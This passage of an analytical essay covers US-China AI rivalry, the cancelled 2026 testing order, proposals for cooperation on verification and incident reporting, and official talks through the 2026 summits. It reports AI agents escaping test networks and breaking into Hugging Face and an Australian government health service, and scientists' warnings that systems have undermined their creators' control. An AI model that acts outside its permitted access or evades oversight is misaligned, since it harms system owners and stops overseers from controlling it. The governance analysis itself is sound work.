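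Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the US government that spring because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of Wall Street banks to warn them about it (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Officials then drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government their most powerful models 14 to 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangers (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026).

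The scheme was voluntary. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences and that one clause expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. They thought it about as mild as a serious response could be.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the invited executives already in the air, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

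Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Sacks had left his government post in March. He still attended briefings on the draft that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). He then rang Trump on the morning of the ceremony and said he was worried that the voluntary reviews would in effect become licensing and slow American companies, and that a later government might make them compulsory.

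Musk denied the story, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order*. He said he did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Both accounts could be true if Trump had already made his decision when he spoke to Musk.

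China may not have been the real reason for the delay. One source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some sources told Nextgov (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026) that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. If Trump already disliked the order, the race gave him a respectable explanation for a decision he had made on other grounds.

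Zuckerberg and Musk both had a commercial interest, since their companies were developing models that the government might want to test. Industry advocates feared that the order would reduce profits by delaying new models or forcing companies to change them, according to The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order even though they had models of the same kind. Their support could also have been self-interested, because both were already limiting access to their systems most capable of hacking. Reviews would therefore have been less of a burden to them than to a rival that planned to release its models immediately.

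Sacks's worry about the delay had some basis. Estimates of China's lag in 2025 and 2026 ranged from about two to six months, and a 90-day review would take up a good part of that. But a review before release mainly delays sales, and the company can keep improving its next model in the meantime. The draft could therefore have hurt America a little in a race for diffusion, where customers matter, but hardly at all in a race to AGI.

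Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the White House released a new version on 2 June, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models. That maximum is two-thirds shorter than the previous one. The lobbying delayed the order by only 12 days, though if it also caused the cut, it won the companies something valuable. The China argument is evidently a less reliable way to block regulation than Washington insiders suppose.

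### What a speaker's interest can prove

A claim can be true even if its promoters benefit from it. The study helps explain how a false claim about China could have spread, but only evidence from China can show whether the claim was false.

A speaker's interest does affect how much people should trust what he says. When Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", he was also asking for billions of dollars. If he would have said the same thing whether or not the project existed, his claim was no evidence that it did. Nvidia deserves the same suspicion. It calls the export controls "misguided", a conclusion many critics of the race narrative share, but it would probably say so even if the controls were working.

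Anthropic is the hardest case for the view that companies talk about China to avoid regulation. Dario Amodei warns that China could overtake America militarily if it builds powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chips, but his company also supported the draft order on testing. A simpler explanation than commercial motive is that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about AGI. Chip controls do hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would gain in the same ways, and the trade group that represents them has opposed stricter controls.

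This should not reassure the critics much. Someone who sincerely believes that the loser will be at China's mercy has a reason to keep promoting the race whatever the consequences, while someone who only wants a contract may stop once he has it. People can also profit from a belief they sincerely hold. After Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for racing, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

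The choice of episodes also limits what the study can show. It drew on a search for cases in which technology companies and their allies invoked China, which turned up many. To find out whether self-interest explains the race rhetoric, a researcher would also have to look at people with nothing to gain from it. While preparing the AI Action Plan, the White House received more than 10,000 comments from companies, universities, unions and private citizens. Comparing how often each group mentioned China, and what it asked for, would be a much better test. If ordinary citizens brought up China as often as AI companies did, the race claim would owe less to corporate interests than the study suggests.

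Calling race talk a pretext is also in some tension with calling it dangerous. If, as Edelman suspects, officials use it to justify what they were going to do anyway, persuading them to stop using it would change very little. The critics can reply that a lobbyist may say something he doubts to a senator who believes it. This seems the most plausible explanation of how the claim could be both insincere and influential, and it is consistent with the unanimity at the 2025 hearing. Edelman would not have accepted all of the critics' case, though, because he thinks China really does have a political and economic drive that revolves around a race.

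### The authors' own ties

The same test applies to the study's authors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, where Hashim is the editor. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu disclosed both funding ties in her article, just after naming the foundation among those who had shaped Biden's policy.

The authors show some independence by criticising their own funder, which makes that part of the account more credible. Their interests are less reassuring on regulation. The foundation works on global catastrophic risks, and people in that field tend to support the kind of safety rules that companies have used the China argument to oppose. Ó hÉigeartaigh also has professional reasons to favour cooperation with China. However, anyone can check most of the episodes in congressional transcripts, advertisements and company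 submissions without relying on the authors.

### Whether voters accept the argument

The race argument seems to have persuaded politicians more than the public. Fewer than half of the Americans in Pew's 2026 poll thought it very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and people who believe China is ahead do not necessarily want to race it.

Republican voters also seem to want more oversight than the politicians they elect. Kahn reports a poll, published by the Future of Life Institute the day after Trump called off the signing, in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing of AI models before release and 87% thought the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and both questions made oversight sound attractive. Neither figure shows what people would say if they thought testing might let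 China catch up.

Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey did mention such downsides, but its respondents weakly favoured both racing and cooperating, probably because many had not thought much about either. A better poll would ask half its respondents about safety testing alone and the other half about testing that might reduce America's lead over China. The difference in support between the two groups would show how much the race argument helps the companies that use it.

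Those companies have tried to win over voters as well as officials. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The companies have not convinced all of Trump's supporters. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 others asked him to make testing compulsory.

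### The Bennett School anthology

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection that the Bennett School published in June, also criticises the race narrative, but focuses less on who promotes it than on what it leaves out. Verity Harding, who led the project, was the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind. The contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro and two special envoys for the Paris AI summit, Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné. An abridged edition was ready for a meeting at Jesus College in January 2026.

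The contributors argue that talk of a race hides the political, economic and institutional forces that shape AI. They also think it narrows governments' choices and endangers the values the competition is supposed to protect, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Trump's explanation for postponing the order on AI testing is a fair example of how talk of a race narrows choices. He treated a voluntary check on dangerous software as a question about China, although the immediate worry was that hackers could break into American banks.

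The anthology shows that doubts about the race narrative extend well beyond people who work on existential risk. It is weaker evidence that the doubts are correct. Harding and her colleagues set out to challenge the narrative, so the contributors' agreement is not surprising, and none of the dozen people they name comes from a Chinese institution.

The collection also aims to find other ways to describe the geopolitics of AI, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did in 2018. The lobbying record suggests why this has been difficult. AI companies can use the claim of a race to ask for money, data and lighter rules, and they pay people to repeat it, but few of them would gain much from a more accurate description. Governments such as those of Britain, France and Japan might gain from one, because in a contest between two superpowers they can do little except choose a side and buy its products.

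## 2025–2026: Which kinds of cooperation rivals could accept

Countries other than the United States and China can still choose what to discuss with each of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a call for "carefully scoped" engagement between Britain and China on advanced AI that criminals or terrorists might misuse, or that might "go rogue". The two governments were unlikely to settle their differences over human rights or Chinese influence operations, but their security interests coincided on these dangers.

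This aim is more modest than that of the 2020 paper, which was to reduce mistrust through translation and academic exchange. Carefully scoped cooperation is limited to tasks that rivals can safely share despite their mistrust. Ó hÉigeartaigh has supported this kind of cooperation. In 2023 he helped write a proposal for certifying countries' AI rules, and in 2025 he signed a joint statement with Chinese scientists.

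### Sorting research by its risks

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which AI safety tasks rivals could safely share. Their 22-person team included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, but nobody from a Chinese institution. They identified four ways joint safety research could harm a participating country.

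1. It could make AI more powerful everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful.
2. It could help the rival more than the country itself, especially if the country is ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about other things. Researchers who want to know how badly an AI could damage a power grid have to know where the grid is weak.
4. It could let the rival do harm directly, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

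Ó hÉigeartaigh was not involved in this work, but when Bucknall and colleagues discuss the first danger, they cite a 2023 report he co-wrote. They then apply the four tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool | Better |
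| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government could push for standards that favour its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner could use them to build something harmful | Worse |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone attack computer networks | Testers could reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Worse |

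Verification is relatively easy for rivals to accept because it usually confirms a claim that a country has already made. If China says how much compute a company used, the Americans would learn little about building a better model from confirming the figure. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Both the United States and Russia have left the treaty, which makes it a less encouraging precedent.

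Evaluations are riskier because testers look for the most a model can do, and their methods may also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

Whether rivals could accept a project depends more on its details than on its label. Testing models for false or biased answers is a kind of evaluation, but it involves few secrets. A verification device inside a chip could require each side to explain how its chips work.

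Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a useless project could pass their tests. This may make protocols in particular look better than they are, because rivals can write down what they both already know without revealing anything, but will not learn much from doing so.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Rivals also need a way to apply common rules to their companies without letting foreign inspectors in. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the paper's 12 authors but not one of the three corresponding authors, so others probably led the work.

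Governments would agree on minimum safety standards, and each would enforce them on its own companies. In Trager and colleagues' version, a company would need a licence to train a model using more than about a trillion trillion calculations, a threshold they expected to change as methods improved. Large data centres would need licences too. An international organisation would audit each government and certify it if its laws met the standards and it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips.

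Under this scheme, no international inspector would have to enter OpenAI or DeepSeek. National regulators would act as a "firewall", passing on evidence that they were doing their job while keeping the companies' methods secret. Trager and colleagues wanted to stop countries from using an international inspectorate to learn technical secrets, as some are thought to have done with the nuclear one.

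The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the organisation's minimum standards. The United States and China therefore already use this method in one industry. Trager and colleagues note that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. Governments also have little reason to disagree about preventing crashes, whereas Trager and colleagues admit that the major powers' interests in AI diverge.

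The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, where the 2020 paper said agreement mattered most. Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer and thought civilian rules could serve as a trial run. But an army could adapt a licensed civilian model, and no auditor would check what the army did with it.

It is also unclear who would run the organisation. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. This would give the United States and China a reason to join, but it would also let them help to judge themselves. Trager and colleagues were unsure whether the organisation should belong to the United Nations. Beijing has backed talks on a governing institution within the UN, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects evidence for the view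 that China is willing to cooperate.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have agreed

Scientists have discussed common rules at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since October 2023. Their first statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended "red lines" for AI. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

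At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that would prohibit AI from copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, deceiving its creators, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. BAAI, the Beijing institute where Zeng Yi had worked, was a partner in that meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A year later, BAAI was on the US Entity List.

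In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to support emergency planning and independent research on verification, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They also wanted developers to show domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the next statement, in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories warned that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that a fifth meeting,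 in London in 2026, produced a declaration on the same danger.

Red lines are easy to sign before anyone wants to cross them. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and two years later his company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This might not break the rule if people still approved each change, but the scientists would have to define "autonomously" before anyone could enforce the rule. American companies face the same question. An Anthropic researcher signed in Venice, and Anthropic is also working towards self-improving AI.

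### An incident channel from start to finish

Reporting AI incidents to a rival is a good test of carefully scoped cooperation, and the two governments announced a channel for it in September 2026. Bucknall and colleagues thought countries should first agree on a definition of an incident. They would then have to agree which incidents to report, to whom and in how much detail. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Bucknall and colleagues did not design a full channel, so the one described here is only an illustration.

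Suppose an American company is testing a new agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes from the test network, much as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face, and gets into a server in Shenzhen. The company tells its American regulator within a day. The regulator confirms that the incident meets the agreed threshold, for instance that an AI acted outside its developer's limits and reached computers in the other country, and sends a short notice to its Chinese counterpart. The Chinese regulator acknowledges the notice, searches Chinese networks and reports what it finds. A month later the Americans send a general explanation of the cause.

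| Subject | What the Americans send | What they withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | When it began, which Chinese systems the agent reached and whether it is still active | What else the company was testing |
| Detection | Network addresses and files that reveal the agent's presence | How American agencies monitor networks |
| The model | The fact that an AI agent acted outside its limits | The model itself, its training methods and its full test results |
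| The software flaw it used | A temporary way to block the agent | Instructions for exploiting the flaw, until a repair is available |

A notice gives the Chinese time to remove the agent. It also helps the Americans, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. Suppose the officials would make that mistake 30% of the time without a notice and 10% with one, and the Americans rate the harm from retaliation at 100. The notice then reduces the Americans' expected harm by 20, so it is worth sending if they rate the harm from embarrassment and lost secrecy at less than 20, even if China never sends a notice in return.

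If an incident stays inside an American laboratory, sharing a report of it would help Chinese developers avoid the same mistake, but the Americans would benefit only if safer Chinese AI also protected them or if China shared its own mistakes. The two governments would probably do better to start by sharing reports of incidents that cross the border.

The most dangerous abuse of the channel would be for a government to attack a rival's network on purpose and then report an accident. If Chinese officials came to expect this, they might suspect an attack 28% of the time even after receiving a notice, and sending one would save the Americans only 2. Chinese investigators could compare the notice with their own records, though these might not show what the Americans had intended. A notice would be more believable if it arrived before the Chinese discovered the break-in themselves.

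The government that receives a notice could also abuse it by exploiting the software flaw on other countries' computers, publishing the notice to embarrass the sender or asking repeated questions to learn about the model. A standard form, a limit on questions and a promise of confidentiality would reduce these risks, although the sender could not enforce the promise.

Incidents that one government failed to report would be harder to deal with, because the other would often never know about them. A company might also hide an incident from its own regulator, especially if reporting it could lead to a lawsuit. The channel would therefore work much better if both countries had laws that required companies to report incidents to their regulators.

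### Whether joint work strengthens the rival

A critic of cooperation can object that making AI safer often makes it more useful. An army will rely more heavily on a system it can control, so a joint advance in alignment might improve China's weapons. Bucknall and colleagues accept that safety research can sometimes make a system more suitable for deployment.

Which kinds of cooperation a country could accept depends on whether it has more to fear from a rival's AI working or failing. Some failures would cause harm outside the rival's borders. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) points out that someone in any country could use a badly protected model to design a dangerous pathogen. A similar fear of accidents led the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its nuclear locks in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it also helped that the early locks were simple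 enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

The same reasoning supports sharing a way to stop an AI from copying itself, but not a way to make a drone hit its target more reliably. Much useful safety research is already public, and Chinese laboratories expect to borrow American solutions, so cooperating on that research reveals little they could not already read.

### Whom the Chinese participants speak for

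Chinese scientists and their Western colleagues may sincerely want red lines without having any power to bring them about. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe visiting China to discuss the loss of control over AI. They returned convinced there was a basis for structured talks, but they had gone as researchers and did not represent the American government.

Some of the Chinese participants have official connections. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement worked at a think tank under the industry ministry, and the scientists met senior officials during their visits to Beijing and Shanghai. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to *World AI Conference Recap*. People this close to the government would be unlikely to take such positions if it strongly objected.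 This is evidence that Beijing tolerates the idea, but not that it would agree to be bound by it.

Xi mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a July 2026 speech. But DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* described it as unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment in the sense AI safety researchers use. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested that the party also wants to protect human judgement and power more broadly. US and Chinese delegations could therefore agree to keep AI "under human control" but mean different things by it.

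Rules are better evidence of China's position on AI safety than speeches are. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that standards from TC260, China's official cybersecurity standards committee, take a similar approach. If Chinese regulators made such tests compulsory, foreign governments would have less need to ask whom the scientists represent.

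### Promises that nobody can check

The Soviet Union's breach of the germ-weapons treaty is a good reason not to rely on promises. Chinese writers make a similar point about AI. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from several countries to develop independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or a model's inner workings. Dong hopes these checks will make deception harder and more costly, but considers it naive to think verification can take politics out of technology altogether.

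The tools for verifying an ambitious agreement are not ready. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for checking how compute is used are still at an early stage. Mathematical proofs can show that some software meets its specification, but they don't yet work for language models or for complex agents that deal with people. A country might also hide a flaw in a checking tool so that it could falsely appear to comply. Developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws would make this harder.

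Rivals can work on verification tools before they agree on any limits. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure nuclear explosions, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. Other kinds of cooperation depend less on verification because cheating does less harm.

| Proposal | If the other side cheats | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
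| Notices of incidents that reach the rival's systems | The sender still reduces the risk of retaliation | Self-interest |
| Publishing ways to keep AI under control | The publisher still benefits if the rival uses them | Self-interest |
| Open research on verification | Outsiders can look for hidden flaws | Self-interest |
| Reports of accidents inside laboratories | The honest side gives away lessons and gets none back | Trust |
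| Joint testing of advanced models | The cheat may steal secrets or tamper with the tests | Trust |
| Red lines and limits on training | The honest side may fall behind | Verification |
| Certification of countries | The cheat keeps its foreign markets until auditors catch it | Verification |

The proposals that depend on self-interest could begin at once, but they would do little to stop a race. Proposals that could restrain a race need verification, so the case for achievable, useful cooperation is much stronger on accidents than on limits to AGI.

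### Whether chip controls and cooperation can coexist

Beijing could make its participation in talks depend on relief from American chip controls. A US president who wanted a diplomatic success might then trade chips for promises that nobody could check. The risk is smallest with incident notices, because both countries gain from sending them and neither should need concessions from the other to take part. Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chips also suggest that it might not offer much in return for relief.

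Export controls need not rule out cooperation. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms-control treaties with it. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

Trager and colleagues included export controls in their plan, so a country could lose access to chips if it failed to regulate its AI companies properly. Present American controls are different because China cannot escape them by regulating AI well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing down competitors as one of the two priorities of a country racing to AGI, and Chinese officials could reasonably see the controls that way. Certification might not change much for China, because Trager and colleagues expected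 it to be necessary but probably not sufficient for buying chips. China could pass the audit and still get none, and its main reason to join would then be access to foreign markets.

Export controls also interfere with particular projects. Because BAAI is on the Entity List, American researchers might need a licence to help it build a verification tool. The controls are a bigger problem for checks inside chips, because they push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, and Beijing would be reluctant to let Americans study those closely enough to design a device for them. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that would work with any chips a data centre used, but these are still at an early stage. Controls that slow Chinese AI today could therefore make a verifiable agreement harder to reach later.

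## 2023–2026: Official talks from Bletchley Park to the Trump–Xi summits

Only governments can enforce the red lines that scientists draft for AI. American and Chinese officials reached several agreements on AI between 2023 and 2026, but none was a treaty or set a penalty for breaking it. The agreements differed a good deal in how much each government promised to do and in whether both governments described them in the same words.

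### Whether to invite China to Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He invited China, and several members of his own party objected. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to any agreement made at the summit. Sunak replied that there could be no serious strategy for AI "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

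Under Sunak's compromise, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended the opening day, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The next day Sunak met a smaller group of allied governments and AI companies, who agreed, without China, that governments should help test the most powerful models before release.

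The declaration's signatories accepted that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. They promised to keep talking and to support shared research, but each country remained free to decide what to do about the risks. Truss's doubts about China's reliability hardly mattered, because the declaration imposed no duty that China could break. Her doubts would have been a better argument against including China in the agreement on testing.

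Shared alarm explains the Bletchley Declaration better than cultural understanding does. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and in May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives had publicly compared the risk from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The text was so general that the US and China could sign it without learning anything about each other's values. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign voluntary safety commitments there, alongside OpenAI and Google.

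### The Geneva talks

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment called this a modest result and noted that the form and substance of the talks remained unclear.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with different aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and treated the meeting as a specialist channel for managing risks. Chinese officials seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done.

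The two governments published separate accounts afterwards rather than a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They held no second round under Biden. Fudan University's chronology of the talks describes the discussions as in-depth, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls their outcomes "modest".

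The meeting took place because both presidents wanted calmer relations after a bad year, but it did not commit their governments to anything. Better mutual understanding would probably not have achieved much more, because the two governments wanted incompatible things on chip exports and neither had misread the other.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. This affirmation changed China's public position. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and in May an American official had urged China and Russia to match it.

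The promise is still narrow, because it does not cover early-warning systems or the machine advice that a leader would rely on in a crisis. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, recommends retaliation and leaves a president six minutes to decide. If the president agrees, a human has made the decision and the government has kept its promise. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance.

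The promise was possible largely because it committed each government to something it already had reason to do. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. Trade bargaining does not explain the promise, because Washington announced another round of chip restrictions about two weeks later. Nor did the two countries need to share an outlook. The scholars from Cambridge and Beijing had said in 2020 that agreement mattered most on military AI, and the two governments reached it on the military question where their interests coincided most clearly.

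### The break in 2025

The talks stopped when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had advised Trump's transition team to resume the talks. That person recalled that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem interested.

At a summit in Paris that February, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with about 60 other signatories, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". By April the United States and China were in a trade war, and American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145%.

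In July the two governments announced rival programmes within three days of each other. In its AI Action Plan, the White House promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China's premier, Li Qiang, then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The proposal let Beijing present itself as the more cooperative power while committing to little, since supporting a new body doesn't constrain a government until that body has rules to enforce. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that year that there was more scope for cooperation than people understood, but they could point to little in official relations to support this.

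Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed a truce in the trade war. The Chinese government listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation in its account of the meeting, but the two countries did not resume talks on AI afterwards.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's Mythos arrived the following spring and alarmed Washington with its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Shortly before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials described quiet discussions about reviving the talks and setting up an emergency channel. They said alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

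During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Like the 2023 agreement near San Francisco, this committed the two governments to a meeting.

Shared alarm is the best explanation for this step. The AI talks did not resume after the Busan summit in October 2025, when there was a trade truce but no alarming new model. They resumed in May 2026, when there was a summit, a truce and an alarming new model. Two summits are not enough to prove the point, and both presidents also wanted something to announce. But the American officials involved gave the same explanation, even though the administration usually said that safety worries would slow the country down.

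The two governments did not entirely share the alarm, however, because part of what worried the Americans was China. The administration later pressed Anthropic to switch off access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Fear of a dangerous technology gives two governments a reason to talk, but it can just as easily lead them to tighten controls if they fear the other will use it, and Washington did both in 2026.

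### AI agents break into real systems

Over the summer, AI agents showed that they could cause an international incident without anyone ordering them to. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

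Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it was unclear how Washington and Beijing would reassure each other if agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure.

American officials were already looking into an emergency channel in May, a month before the Australian incident and two months before the one at Hugging Face, so the breaches did not start the diplomacy. They more likely gave the officials a concrete problem for the channel to solve and made the idea harder to dismiss as fanciful.

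### Company leaders call for a slower pace

The breaches also changed how the heads of American AI companies talked about the pace of AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Two years earlier Amodei had hoped that democracies would turn their lead in AI into an "eternal 1991". Sam Altman, who in 2017 had warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

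They committed to much less than they called for. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators may catch dangers early, but they need not slow a company down much. Coordinating on pace would have been a bigger sacrifice, and each company could wait for the others to act, as one would expect from the economists' model of racing firms. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models later that month, but after more trouble with its own agents and not as part of an agreement.

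Just after his government announced a new AI dialogue with China, Trump ruled out slowing AI development, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He seems to have seen no contradiction, and the two positions are compatible as long as the dialogue deals with accidents and leaves the pace of development alone.

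The companies' change of mind probably did little to bring about that dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed to it four months before Amodei's essay. But it weakened an argument that politicians in Washington had relied on for years, that rules should be lighter because China was close behind. When executives made the same argument, politicians could say they were listening to the people who knew the technology best. By September several of those executives were asking for a slower pace, and Trump was repeating the argument without their support.

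### One agreement with two names

The first meeting on AI took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it, according to the Taiwanese UDN report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The officials who negotiated tariffs were now handling AI too, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the American side at Geneva.

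This had advantages, since Bessent and He had already met many times and both could get a decision from their president quickly. But finance officials know less about AI than security council staff, and a quarrel over trade could now interrupt the talks on AI. Paul Triolo, the critic of chip controls, expected the talks to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model", the Washington Examiner reports. Neither government has announced a definition.

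Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet about the summit, which Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the fact sheet, the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November. They had also agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". American officials now use the term for AI in general, a much broader meaning than Aschenbrenner or Ó hÉigeartaigh gives it.

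China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI throughout, even though the White House said the two sides had agreed on a different term. The difference is trivial in itself, but the same thing happened in November on a more important subject.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
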